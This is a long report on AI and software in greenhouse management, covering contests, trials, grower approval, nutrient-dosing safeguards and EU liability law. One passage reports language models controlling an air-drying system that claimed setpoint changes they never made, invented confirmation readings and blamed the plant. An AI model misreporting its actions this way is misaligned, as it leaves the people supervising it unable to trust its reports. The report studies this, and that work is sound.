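| Rank by net profit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cucumber per mole of light | 24.5 g | 22.2 g | 20.1 g |
| Information about the plants | Manual measurements | None | Manual measurements |
| Control of irrigation and fruit pruning | Yes | No | Yes |

If 1,000 moles of usable light had reached each square metre of crop, the experts' crop would have produced 24.5 kg of cucumbers per square metre and the twin's 20.1 kg. The experts had planned to harvest 94 cucumbers per square metre and got 119.5, mainly because they left more fruit on the plants in the last five or six weeks. They aimed for a vigorous crop because they assumed the harvest would pay for the electricity, heat and CO2, and it did.

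The learned controller received the weather and the greenhouse climate but no measurements of the plants. It therefore couldn't correct itself if the real crop grew differently from the simulated crop it had trained on, which Dieleman and colleagues call a major limitation. It had help from copying the experts' control for the first three weeks, but it had to work with a fixed pruning strategy that limited the number of fruits. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what software could do with full control, or without any help.

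The digital twin compared the cost of its actions with the value of the cucumbers it expected over the next two weeks. A fruit took about 14 days to grow, so the calculation probably included little of the benefit of a stronger plant to later fruits. If extra light cost €0.30 per square metre and added €0.20 of cucumbers within two weeks and another €0.25 after that, a program that counted only the first two weeks would leave the lamps off, although turning them on would earn €0.15. The twin spent the least of the three on electricity, heat and CO2, but it lost more money from its smaller harvest than it saved on these inputs.

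The net profit calculation may also have put the twin at a disadvantage because it used constant prices. The twin used more electricity when power was cheap, so its average price per kilowatt-hour was the lowest.

It's unclear how much of the experts' lead came from climate control. Dieleman and colleagues note that pruning may explain some of the difference in how well the crops used light. The experts could also remove leaves at the top of the plants and switch between heating systems, which neither program could do. Better temperature advice from an AI adviser wouldn't close whatever part of the gap came from pruning.

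The winner in AGROS was, in effect, a grower with advisers, although the advisers were people.

WUR ran a similar comparison from January to May 2026, with a digital twin in one greenhouse, an AI algorithm in another, and growers and experts in the third. These growers first assessed the crop from a dashboard, then went inside to check their assessment. WUR's *AGROS II* reports that the twin controlled the climate and water effectively and that the growers' production matched their plan. It gives no yields or profits, and no result for the AI algorithm, so it doesn't show whether software now matches expert growers.

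### One compartment for each method

The contests and the 2023 AGROS trial tested each method in only one compartment at a time. Compartments with the same equipment can still differ, for example because one has a leaky vent or an outbreak of disease, so a difference in results may not come from the method. Growing hundreds of plants in each compartment doesn't solve this problem, because they all share that compartment's conditions.

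All five AI teams in the cherry tomato contest made more profit than the growers, but all five comparisons used the same growers' compartment, so bad luck in that one compartment could explain all five results. If all six competitors were equally good and luck alone decided the order, the growers would finish last one time in six.

If the five AI teams and the growers were equally skilled, at least one AI team would still beat the growers five times in six. So although a single AI winner, as in the cucumber contest, is good evidence that software can grow cucumbers, it is weak evidence that software is better than growers.

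Automatoes' lead of €3.76 per square metre over the growers is harder to attribute to luck than the fifth team's lead of €0.09, but nobody can say how much harder without knowing how much profit varies between compartments under the same management. If the standard deviation of that profit were €1, the difference between two such compartments would have a standard deviation of about €1.40, which is more than Koala's lead of €1.29 over the lettuce reference.

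One group of growers can't represent the whole profession either. Few farms can call on a crop physiologist, a cultivation expert and an irrigation expert, as the grower in AGROS could. A program that does worse than a grower with that support might still do better than an average grower, and much better than a novice.

The contests used six compartments, enough to test two methods in three compartments each. Lettuce would be a good crop for such a trial because it spends only about six weeks in the greenhouse, so researchers could repeat the trial several times a year and swap the methods between compartments.

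### Koidra's trials in Ohio and Ontario

The captain of Sonoma, who later also led Koala, founded the software company Koidra after the 2018 contest. Koidra has since tested its software in larger greenhouses.

At Ohio State University, the software and an expert grower each managed 482 square metres of cherry tomatoes from late June to mid-November. The software's compartment yielded 9.6% more over 13 weeks of production, according to HortiDaily's *AI outperforms conventional cherry tomato growing by 9.6%*, which relies on Koidra's account. The article gives no figures for profit or energy use. In WUR's cherry tomato contest, the growers had one of the largest harvests but the lowest profit, so a higher yield alone doesn't show which compartment was better managed.

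The Ontario trials took place at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large commercial cucumber grower. Tran (2025) reports the results on behalf of Koidra in *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses*.

| Trial | Growers' yield (kg/m²) | Software's yield (kg/m²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant, April–October 2022 | 17.06 | 21.93 | +28.5% |
| Mini cucumber, July–October 2022 | 13.7 | 15.9 | +16.1% |
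| Mini cucumber, winter 2024–25 | 8.69 | 7.55 | −13% |

Growers controlled the lamps in both zones during the first two trials. In the eggplant trial, the software followed rules that Koidra had written down with expert growers and government researchers. It beat the growers by 28.5%, which is surprising for a system that imitates experienced growers. The software may have applied the rules more consistently, or its zone may have been better for the crop. Repeating the trial with the zones swapped would help distinguish these explanations.

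In the third trial, the software also controlled the lamps. The company planted its crop about three weeks after the growers planted theirs. The later crop grew through darker weeks and received a third less light. Tran therefore compares yield per mole of light, which was 29% higher for the software.

A separate verification report had compared the yield with the electricity the lamps used, and that comparison favours the growers. The lamps supplied nearly the same amount of light in both zones, and the software's crop yielded about 17% less per mole of lamplight. Tran reasonably objects that this ignores the extra sunlight on the growers' crop. But dividing by total light can favour the crop that received less of it, because plants tend to grow less from each extra mole as the light gets stronger. Tran argues that this effect is small in winter. Even so, no formula can fully correct for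 planting the two crops in different weeks.

The software's zone also used 21% less heat during the weeks when both crops were growing. Crop age may explain some of this, since small plants release less moisture, which takes less heating and venting to remove. The report's main summary gives higher figures than its tables, with 31.9% instead of 29.4% for yield per mole of light and 24.7% instead of 21.1% for heat.

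### A simulated year of crops

There are few trials, partly because real crops take months to grow. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether AI agents can learn to manage an unfamiliar greenhouse. The agents are language models that can take actions, such as planting a crop or reading a sensor.

Each agent gets four simulated compartments for a year. It chooses six settings for each crop, including the day and night temperatures and the hours of lamplight. A crop takes 180 days, and after planting, the agent can't change the settings and can only destroy the crop or let it finish. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings, and a separate program calculates the profit they would make under the weather of three other years.

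| Method | Average profit over 48 simulated sites (€/m²) |
|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser that starts from a standard grower setting | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 |

After a year of experiments, the language models did only about as well as a setting that growers could have used from the first day. The models nearly always waited for the first crops to finish before planting more, so the sensor readings they took in the meantime couldn't influence the next planting. The optimiser did use such readings to plan new crops, but they didn't improve its results either.

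These were low-cost models, averaging less than ten US cents per simulated year, and stronger models may do better. The optimiser also had an advantage because the language models weren't given the standard grower setting. But its success suggests that an adviser could sensibly start from what growers already do and search for improvements close to that.

The simulation can't show how the agents would compare with an expert, because its standard setting stays the same all season, while a real grower would adjust it. Ding and Feng also acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the simulation to a real greenhouse and that it failed an external check of temperature and humidity. When they increased the heat exchange through the side walls, the optimiser's lead shrank, and one language model slightly outperformed the optimiser.

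### The missing comparison

A farm that buys a program has to decide whether to let it advise or control. The trials above mostly compare a program in control with growers who don't have it, so they leave out growers who use its advice.

Suppose growers make €20 per square metre on their own and the program makes €22. A trial comparing the two would favour the program. But if growers who receive the program's advice make €23, the farm should keep them in charge. If they make only €20.50, they are probably rejecting a lot of good advice, and leaving the decisions to them costs the farm €1.50 per square metre. The owner might still have other reasons to leave the grower in charge.

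Testing the same software as both an adviser and a controller should be technically feasible. Koidra planned a recommendation mode for its Ontario system and promotes the software as a way to improve growers' decisions. Yet the trials in Ohio and Ontario compared software in control with growers working without it. The fifth contest in WUR's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, announced for 2026, is again for software that grows crops autonomously.

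WUR's next AGROS II trial, planned for 2027, should come closer. Growers will use a digital twin in the daily management of the climate and water, and they will remain in control. WUR doesn't mention any comparison groups in its announcement. To find out what the advice is worth, the trial would need most of these:

| Group | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Growers with their usual tools | How well growers do without the twin |
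| Growers with the twin's measurements and forecasts, but no recommendations | Whether better information is enough |
| Growers with the twin's recommendations, free to reject them | What the advice adds |
| The same twin in control | What the farm gains or loses by leaving the decision with the grower |

The information-only group is easy to overlook, but many of the Slovenian farmers with soil sensors looked at the measurements and made their own watering decisions. If growers with a digital twin do the same, a better harvest would be evidence of the value of its measurements and forecasts, not of its advice.

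Every group that uses the twin should run the same version of the software with the same goal, and all groups should control the same equipment and pruning. Otherwise the advised growers could beat the twin because they had more ways to influence the crop, as the experts did in the first AGROS trial.

The twin should save its recommendations in every group, even where nobody sees them. Researchers could then check how often growers without the advice did what it recommended.

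The growers' 2026 crop can't replace a comparison group without the twin, because the weather will be different and the growers will have another year of experience.

Four groups with three compartments each would need twelve compartments. With six, WUR could leave out the information-only group, give each of the other three groups two compartments and repeat the trial the following year. The advised and unadvised compartments would need different growers, because a grower can't forget what they learned from the twin in one compartment when making decisions in another.

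## Which decisions to leave with the grower

Until a trial compares the same software as an adviser and as a controller, farms have to choose between the two roles for each decision without that evidence. Four properties of a decision can help them choose: how urgent it is, whether it is reversible, whether sensors measure what matters, and whether it involves choosing goals.

### Four properties of a decision

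If the crop starts to wilt before the grower can respond to a request for approval, their judgement is no use, however good it is. When a decision can wait, it doesn't have to go to the grower, but the delay from asking them does much less harm.

Reversibility is worth checking both for acting wrongly and for failing to act. Starting a backup pump unnecessarily wastes some electricity, but leaving it off when it's needed can kill the crop, so the pump should start by default. With a pesticide, waiting is usually safer because the chemical can't be removed from the leaves, and a night's delay rarely does much harm.

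A grower who sees only the program's own readings can seldom catch its mistakes. The grower contributes most when they can find out something the program can't, for example by turning over a leaf or asking the worker who was there that morning.

How quickly a decision must be made, whether it can be reversed and what the sensors can measure all affect whether the grower or the system would decide better. Choosing goals also raises the question of who is entitled to choose. Even a perfect forecast of fuel savings and lost fruit is not enough to determine how much risk of a bad month the owner should accept.

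A decision can be urgent and still involve a choice of goals. Suppose the mains power fails and the generator can run the pumps in only one of two lettuce compartments. The power has to be switched within minutes, but which crop to save is a commercial choice. The owner can make that choice in advance by ranking the compartments, and the software can then switch the power without waiting for approval.

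### Six greenhouse decisions

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Do sensors capture what matters? | Choice of goals? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure in a thin-film system | Minutes | Starting a backup, yes; wilting, not always | Yes | No | Automatic, with a message afterwards |
| Nutrient dosing | Usually an hour or more | Yes, by dilution | Total salts only | In the target, not the dose | Automatic within limits; the grower sets the target |
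| Overnight temperature | Hours | Partly | The air, but not all of the crop | Yes | The grower sets a range; automatic inside it |
| Fruit pruning | Days | No | Poorly | Yes | Recommendation |
| Pesticide treatment | Hours to days | No | Poorly | Yes | Recommendation, after a person has checked the plants and the label |
| Discarding a crop | Usually days | No | Partly | Yes | Forecasts for the grower and owner, who decide |

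The pump is the easiest case. *Hydro hints* (Nelson, Langellotto and Nackley, 2025) warns that a pump or power failure in a thin-film system can make plants wilt immediately, and calls backup pumps and power crucial. SARE (2022), a US sustainable farming programme, gives that warning only for aeroponics, where nozzles mist bare roots, and expects thin-film crops to suffer only after a longer interruption. In both systems, the backup shouldn't wait for someone to answer a message. Virginia Cooperative Extension advises growers to consider keeping a backup pump, and a simple flow switch could start one without any AI. A worker repairing the pipes needs a way to lock the pump off.

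These properties of a decision vary from farm to farm. The same pump failure is much less urgent where the plants sit over 10 to 20 cm of solution, and the grower there may well have time to look before anything restarts.

Nutrient doses and nutrient targets call for different arrangements. There may be forty doses a day, and a single wrong one is easy to correct if someone notices it. The target deserves more thought. *How Efficient Are Hydroponic Lettuce Production Systems in Nutrient Usage* (Vought, Bayabil and Martin-Ryals, 2025) reports very little difference in weight between lettuce grown for 35 days at an EC of 1.2 mS/cm and at 1.6 mS/cm, with four separate systems at each level. Nitrogen, phosphorus and calcium built up in the water because the dosers added more than the plants needed. An EC doser can't correct this, since it adds the same mixture whenever total salts fall.

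Vought and colleagues suggest that growers could start at an EC of 1.2 and match later doses to the crop's growth stage. In the Ohio lettuce experiments, however, a higher EC raised the yield once a machine controlled pH. Because the evidence is mixed, it makes sense for the grower to keep choosing the target and the recipe, using laboratory results, while the pump handles the doses.

Choosing the overnight temperature means weighing money against risk. Xiao and colleagues point out that growers may put the condition of the crop before profit, because a crop takes a long time to grow and the economics are uncertain. A grower who gives up €44 a night per hectare to avoid two humid hours may be doing so to reduce the risk of mould, and software should not treat that choice as an error. The grower can express the preference once by setting a range, as in van Beveren's rose greenhouse.

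Removing fruit from a truss is irreversible, but a grower who leaves too many can still remove some the next week. In doubtful cases it's therefore usually better to wait, although the extra fruits will use sugars in the meantime. The right number of fruits depends on the plant's vigour, which people still measure partly by hand, and on whether the farm wants more fruit now or a stronger plant later. A crew has to do the pruning anyway, so having the grower approve the plan adds almost no delay.

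A pesticide treatment needs someone who has looked at the plants. *AgriSense* tests networks that recognise plant diseases from photographs. The best one was right 99% of the time on new images from the collection it had trained on, but only 27% of the time on 238 images from elsewhere. In all 283 examples for the system's separate spraying model, the label was "spray" exactly when the written request named one of three diseases. A model could therefore learn to predict the label from the disease names alone, without examining the strawberries. *AgriSense* treats the output as a proposal, which seems right. The grower also has to consider the harvest date, the buyer's residue rules and any beneficial insects in the greenhouse.

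Discarding a crop is the hardest decision to reverse. In the simulated greenhouses that Ding and Feng built, an agent that stopped a crop early got nothing for it. The three language models stopped a crop in only one of the 288 simulated years in which they could read the sensors during growth. That may have been sensible, since the study doesn't test whether stopping more often would have been better. A real grower also has to consider delivery contracts, viruses that could spread to the next compartment, and the crew's work for the coming month. Software can forecast what the crop will earn if it is kept, but the owner should decide whether to discard it.

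### When approval pays

For decisions in the middle of the table, a simple model helps to show whether asking the grower is worth the trouble. It compares two arrangements for the same recommendation, one in which the software acts alone and one in which the grower must approve first. Approval pays when

p·h·C > (1 − p)·q·M + d

- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- h is the share of wrong advice that the grower catches.
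- C is the cost of carrying out wrong advice.
- q is the share of right advice that the grower rejects.
- M is the cost of each such rejection.
- d is the cost of delay and attention for each request.

The left side is the average loss that the grower prevents, and the right side is the loss from requiring approval, which includes the good advice the grower rejects and the time approval takes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the advice is wrong, the grower catches half of it, and each mistake that gets through costs €400. The grower also rejects 10% of the right advice, losing €50 each time, and each approval request costs €2 in delay and attention. Requiring approval then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × €400 = €10 of losses per recommendation and costs 0.95 × 0.1 × €50 + €2 = €6.75, so it pays. If a mistake costs only €100, approval prevents €2.50 of losses and still costs €6.75, so the software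 should act alone. Approval breaks even when a mistake costs €270.

A stricter grower isn't always better. Suppose mistakes cost €400 and the grower becomes more suspicious, catching 80% of the wrong advice but also rejecting 30% of the right advice. Approval then prevents €16 of losses but costs €16.25. If the grower instead approves everything, the farm can still say that a person is in charge, but h and q are both zero, so approval costs €2 each time and prevents no losses.

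For the thin-film pump, d could include the loss of the whole crop, which rules out approval whatever the other numbers are. For pruning, d is close to zero.

Farms will have trouble measuring h and q, because that requires knowing which rejected advice was right. The formula also uses averages, so a 1% chance of losing €40,000 counts the same as a certain loss of €400. A farm that couldn't survive the larger loss should keep requiring the grower's approval, even where the formula favors dropping it. The formula also leaves out the practice growers get from making decisions and their claim to choose the goal.

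It also treats each mistake as separate, whereas a single fault can make the software repeat the same mistake until someone stops it.

### A probe stuck at 1.6

If the solution in the 1,000-litre tank is already at its target EC of 2.0 but the probe is stuck at 1.6, the controller calculates a shortfall of 0.4 and adds 2 litres of each concentrate. The tank rises to 2.4, the probe still reads 1.6, and the controller doses again. After five corrections the tank is at 2.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.0, more than twice the upper end of Oklahoma State's range for lettuce. Someone then has to replace half of the solution with fresh water.

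Requiring the grower's approval might not prevent any of this. Every request would show a reading of 1.6, a target of 2.0 and a correctly calculated dose, and a careful grower would approve it. In the formula, h is zero because nothing on the screen reveals the error.

A hand meter that reads 2.0 gives the grower separate information if it works properly. The tank's history can also help because a worker may remember that the last dose made no difference. But if a different person answers each request, they might all miss that the last dose didn't work.

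Probe faults are common enough to plan for. The sensors that Vought and colleagues used drifted, needed frequent calibration and had to be cleaned regularly because living matter grew on them.

### Dose limits, rate limits and automatic stops

Equipment can limit the harm from a stuck probe without human intervention. A dose limit caps each addition, a rate limit caps the additions in a given time, and an automatic stop halts dosing when something looks wrong. Bluelab, which makes hydroponic dosing controllers, tells growers to keep each dose to 0.1 mS/cm or less and to allow time for mixing between doses. If the controller gives 15 doses without measuring a change of at least 0.1 in the right direction, it can stop and raise an alarm.

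The table shows what each protection would do in the example, assuming the plants use no nutrients in the meantime. All limits except Bluelab's are illustrative.

| Protection | True EC of the tank |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 after five corrections, and still rising |
| Doses of 0.1 | 4.0 after 20 doses, and still rising |
| Doses of 0.1, at most two an hour | 4.0 after ten hours, and still rising |
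| Doses of 0.1, stop after 15 without a response | 3.5, then dosing stops |
| Doses of 0.1, stop after 3 without a response | 2.3, then dosing stops |
| At most 0.4 a day without approval | 2.4, then the pump waits for a person |

A dose limit alone only divides the overdose into smaller steps. A rate limit gives people time to notice, which is enough if somebody checks the tank within a few hours, but not over a weekend. An automatic stop ends the overdose, though 15 doses is a generous allowance. A lower number would end it sooner but would also stop the pump more often for harmless reasons, such as slow mixing. The protections also depend on each other. If a farm ignored the advice about dose size and added 0.4 each time, 15 doses would take the tank to 8.0.

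Several other automatic stops would miss this fault. Bluelab's *Dosing Inhibits* describes a setting that halts dosing when the measured EC is below 0.1 or above 6, but 1.6 is an ordinary reading. Bluelab's *Lockouts Explained* describes another, for readings below 0.2, meant to detect a probe that has come out of the water. A high-EC alarm relies on the same stuck probe. Autogrow offers a limit on the number of doses per hour, but if the limit is six and the controller waits half an hour between doses for mixing, the pump never reaches the limit. Growers can also switch off many of these protections, so it's worth checking the settings before relying on them.

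A drifted probe is harder to detect than a stuck one. Suppose the probe reads 0.4 too low but still responds normally. The controller holds the tank at 2.4 while the screen shows 2.0. Every dose changes the reading as expected, so no failed response triggers a stop. Only a separate measurement will reveal the error.

Checking the probe is a better use of a grower's time than approving doses. At 30 seconds each, forty approvals a day take 140 minutes a week, which costs about €47 if the grower's time is worth €20 an hour. A weekly five-minute check with a hand meter costs less than €2 and can reveal a fault that the grower would miss in all 280 approvals.

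### Checking commands before they reach equipment

Software that does more than advise needs similar protection. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found none that issued high-risk commands without human oversight. It concludes that any such move will require software that enforces limits, a fixed fallback controller and independent monitoring of the sensors. None of the prototypes it covers had these. The review counts comfort setpoints as low-risk, but that doesn't apply to greenhouses, where a bad temperature can ruin a crop.

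AgriSense shows why it matters exactly what a check covers. A check on the data going into the model rejected all 52 test inputs that were missing, out of date or out of step with each other. But it accepted all 64 inputs with extreme or impossible numbers, and one reading dated in the future. A separate check on commands sent to the simulated equipment rejected all 90 faults in isolated tests, including out-of-range commands and lost connections. It also stopped the robot in all nine cases where a fault occurred during a treatment.

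A supplier could truthfully say that either check blocked every fault it was designed for, yet the stuck probe would pass both kinds. Its reading of 1.6 is present, recent and plausible, and a 2-litre dose is within any sensible range. The designers' list of faults doesn't include plausible but wrong readings. The designers also describe limits on how far a setpoint may move at once, but only as a design for future work.

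Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested such limits on a real industrial air-drying system at a Korean research institute. Language models tried to bring the air's temperature or moisture into a target band by changing setpoints. Each command first went through a fixed program that checked whether the model was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. The program also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. In hydroponics, the check for recent human changes could stop the nutrient tank's pump from dosing just after a worker has dosed by hand, provided the worker records the dose.

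The models reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The checking program refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they involved a setpoint the model wasn't allowed to use. The refused commands weren't necessarily bad, since the models weren't told their limits and had to discover them through refusals. Fixed limits, like growers, reject some good ideas along with the bad ones. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the air supply.

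The models' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, a model reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. In one of these runs, it issued no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it did report that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. A grower supervising such a system should therefore get the record of actions from the equipment rather than from the model.

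### Control within limits, approval outside them

A farm can give the software different levels of control over different parts of a setting's range. For the night temperature, it could let the software choose anything from 17 to 19 °C, require the grower's approval for anything else between 15 and 21 °C, and block everything beyond that. If the grower doesn't answer a request, the temperature stays between 17 and 19 °C. Most nights then need no attention, and the grower sees only the unusual proposals, where their judgement is most likely to matter.

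The farm also needs a limit on cumulative change. Without one, software allowed to move a setpoint by only 0.1 each day could still raise a tank's target EC by 3.0 in a month.

The inner range can widen as the software builds up a good record, but this takes a long time. After 60 independent decisions without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such decisions without a serious mistake. At one night-temperature decision per night, 60 decisions take two months and 300 take ten.

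The difference can change the result of the approval formula. If a mistake costs €400 and the other numbers stay the same, approval saves more than it costs when 5% of the advice is wrong. When only 1% is wrong, approval prevents €2 of losses and costs €6.95, so the grower could stop approving that type of decision.

The record has to show that the decisions were right, not just that the grower approved them, and it has to come from similar conditions. A new variety, a replaced sensor or a software update is a good reason to narrow the range again until the farm has checked the results.

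### Growers who teach the program

Growers can also influence a program before it takes control, as simulated growers did in Xiao and colleagues' lettuce study. They always favoured the fastest immediate growth, whatever it cost. They took part only in training, and their influence fell to zero before it ended, so nobody approved the finished controller's actions.

Without advice, the controller earned 1.91 guilders per square metre. Profit rose by 8.4% when advice changed the probabilities of the actions the controller tried, and by 6.8% when feedback sometimes replaced its chosen action. Both methods used roughly 10% less energy and CO2 for a similar harvest. A third method, which added the growers' feedback to the controller's reward, reduced profit by 9.4%.

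The two gains come from the best of four settings for how much weight to give the growers' advice. Averaged over all four, the gains are about 5% and 4%. With the heaviest weight, the method that replaced actions did slightly worse than no advice. The growers' knowledge may not explain the improvement, because using an already trained controller as the adviser produced no larger gain. Xiao and colleagues suggest that imperfect advice may help partly by making the program explore more.

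When the growers' feedback was the only reward, profit fell to 0.71 guilders, 63% below the original controller's. Putting feedback in the reward changed the program's goal, whereas suggestions gave it other actions to try, which it could drop if they didn't raise profit. A farm that lets growers train its software should therefore keep their suggestions about actions separate from any change to the goal.

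Real growers couldn't supply this much advice. The simulated growers responded to about 400,000 simulated hours, or about 46 years of work without a break. A farm would have to rely mostly on its old records, which show what its growers did but not whether they were right.

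## Who answers when advice goes wrong

Suppose a company grows lettuce and pays €8,000 a year for advisory software. The software misreads a laboratory report and recommends raising ammonium from a tenth of the nitrogen in the feed to half. The company's hired grower approves the change, and the dosing equipment mixes the new recipe correctly. Too much ammonium damages roots, and ten days later the company has lost a crop worth €50,000.

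The company bears this loss unless it can make somebody else pay. In the EU, whether it can depends mainly on its contracts and national law, because EU laws on AI, machinery and defective products offer little help in recovering the loss of a commercial crop.

### What each party owes

The grower owes the company reasonable care. Supplying half the nitrogen as ammonium is unusual enough in hydroponics that an experienced grower should have questioned it. But employment law in many countries protects employees from paying for ordinary mistakes, so the grower is more likely to be dismissed than to have to pay €50,000.

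The consultant who visits every two weeks probably owes nothing if the recipe changed between visits and nobody asked them about it. If they endorsed the change, they would normally owe the care of a competent professional, and the company might have a better claim against them than against the software supplier. Some vendors refer customers to such professionals. WillFarm, a small farm software vendor, labels its product an "Advisory Tool" in its *Full Disclaimer* (2026) and tells users to check crop decisions with a qualified local professional before acting. Consultants who get these requests would be wise to record which recommendations they checked.

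The equipment maker has a good defence, since its doser carried out the command it received. A faulty probe would change that, but a warranty may give the grower little protection. Orisha, which sells greenhouse automation, warrants its temperature and humidity probe for a year against manufacturing defects only. The warranty excludes damage from "adverse environmental conditions", and the parties could dispute whether greenhouse humidity counts.

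That leaves the software supplier, whose mistake started all this. What it owes depends largely on terms that the company accepted when it subscribed.

### Two suppliers' terms

The Dutch data platform LetsGrow.com publishes its *Terms and Conditions* (2023). Source.ag's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), which cover its North American customers, offer a comparison outside the EU.

| | LetsGrow.com | Source.ag, North America |
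|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for decisions | The customer uses the software "entirely at their own risk" | The customer alone, including for "failures to act" |
| What the supplier promises | Its best efforts, unless a separate agreement promises a result | Professional service that substantially matches the documentation |
| Losses it excludes | Property damage and lost profits, except in cases of intent | Indirect losses, including lost revenue |
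| Most it will pay for a lost crop | 10% of a year's fees, up to €25,000 | Twelve months' fees for the affected service |
| Time to report a fault | Five days after delivery | Twenty days after the breach |

LetsGrow.com's cap would limit the lettuce company's compensation to €800, less than 2% of its loss. The company would probably not get even that, because dead lettuce is property damage. The €25,000 limit matters only to customers who pay more than €250,000 a year.

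Under Source.ag's terms, the company could recover up to a year's fees, or €8,000, if it persuaded a court that the dead crop was a direct loss. The limits don't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. If the supplier had known for months that its program misread laboratory reports and had told nobody, the company could argue gross negligence and claim the full €50,000.

The reporting deadlines also matter because the damage took ten days to show. That is within Source.ag's deadline. It is past LetsGrow.com's deadline if a recommendation counts as a delivery, which the company's terms leave unclear.

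LetsGrow.com also reserves the right to end the licence of a customer who blames it for disappointing harvests. Growers probably blame software for crops that failed for other reasons, and the clause may be a response to that. But it also discourages them from reporting real faults, which the supplier needs to know about.

The American terms are more favorable to the customer than the Dutch ones, but comparing two companies can't show how the legal systems differ. In both places, national or state law determines whether a court will enforce such clauses, and courts in many countries won't let a supplier exclude liability for deliberate harm.

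### If the grower could not have checked

If the screen had shown only "Recipe update available", without the new ammonium figure, no amount of expertise would have helped the grower, and the company could have argued that the supplier designed the software carelessly.

The argument is weaker if the screen showed the figure but a first-season grower didn't know what it meant. The supplier can answer that the company chose who would use the software. LetsGrow.com's terms make the customer solely responsible for assigning trained, expert staff.

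In either version, the clauses on responsibility stay the same. They don't distinguish between advice the grower could have checked and advice they couldn't.

### If the action had a veto window

Suppose the message had been "New recipe starts at 14:10. Press Stop to prevent this", and the grower was in the packing shed without a phone. The recipe would then change under automatic control, without approval from anyone on the farm.

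Source.ag's terms still seem to place the loss on the customer, because not pressing Stop is a failure to act. LetsGrow.com excludes liability for damage from the customer's decisions, so the customer could argue that it made none that afternoon. LetsGrow.com could reply that the customer made its decision when it switched on the veto window, and that it used the software at its own risk anyway.

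A sensible court would ask who chose the length of the window and whether both sides knew that nobody would be watching the screen.

### If the supplier applied the change remotely

If the supplier changes the recipe from its own office without asking, a clause about the customer's decisions fits the case badly. The customer's position is strongest if it never gave permission, because the supplier has then interfered with the customer's equipment.

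If the company had agreed to remote control, the dispute would be about the limits of that agreement. Permission to change the EC by 0.2 doesn't obviously include permission to multiply the ammonium by five. This is a good reason to write the limits into the contract as well as the software.

Software updates raise a similar problem that is harder to notice. LetsGrow.com may change its software without the customer's permission, so the calculation behind a recommendation could change overnight while the approval screen looks the same. The grower would then be approving recommendations from a program that nobody on the farm had tried.

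Even when these facts make the supplier's fault clear, the caps limit what it pays unless the terms or national law set them aside.

### Does the AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system that gives nutrient advice is probably not one. The article requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. If it did apply, a screen that hid the ammonium figure would be hard to reconcile with it.

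A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as policing, hiring or running critical infrastructure. Water supply is on the list, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this to drinking water and wastewater services whose operator a member state has designated as critical. A farm's irrigation doesn't qualify. Greenhouse software may still be on the list if, for example, it evaluates how fast each worker picks tomatoes.

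A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. According to the European Commission, software in a robot that optimises irrigation is not a safety component, but software that targets chemical spraying may be, since a malfunction could harm people nearby.

The irrigation example is questionable. The draft excludes purely financial loss but counts property damage as harm, and a lettuce crop is property. Faulty irrigation software can, within hours, destroy a crop grown in a thin film of water. A footnote allows for exceptions where a failure could endanger people or property. But an ordinary nutrient doser probably doesn't need outside assessment, so its software wouldn't be high-risk even on a generous reading of the footnote.

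In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified that software intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate tasks has no safety function. Such software can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that controls a gas burner for heat and CO2 might qualify, because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

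For the listed uses, a supplier can't avoid high-risk status just by labelling the system "advisory" or adding an approval button, since a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. For safety components, the Commission does consider how much influence the software has over the hazard, but the label alone doesn't determine the status there either.

The July regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components.

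Businesses that provide or use AI, including the lettuce company and its supplier, must already take measures to help their staff understand it, whatever the risk level. They needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. For the lettuce company, showing the grower how to check a recipe would be a good start.

### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

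This rule could cover a system on a greenhouse harvesting robot that stops the arm when a worker comes near and keeps learning to recognize workers. It wouldn't cover a program that learns which recipe produces the heaviest lettuce, because that isn't a safety function. The rule depends more on danger to people than on the amount of learning, so it might not apply to a program even if what it learned led it to kill a crop.

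The July regulation also moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law will therefore set the human oversight requirements for a high-risk harvesting robot.

### Is a lost crop covered by product liability?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising for the lettuce company, because a claimant has to show that a defective product caused the damage but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. An older directive still governs earlier products.

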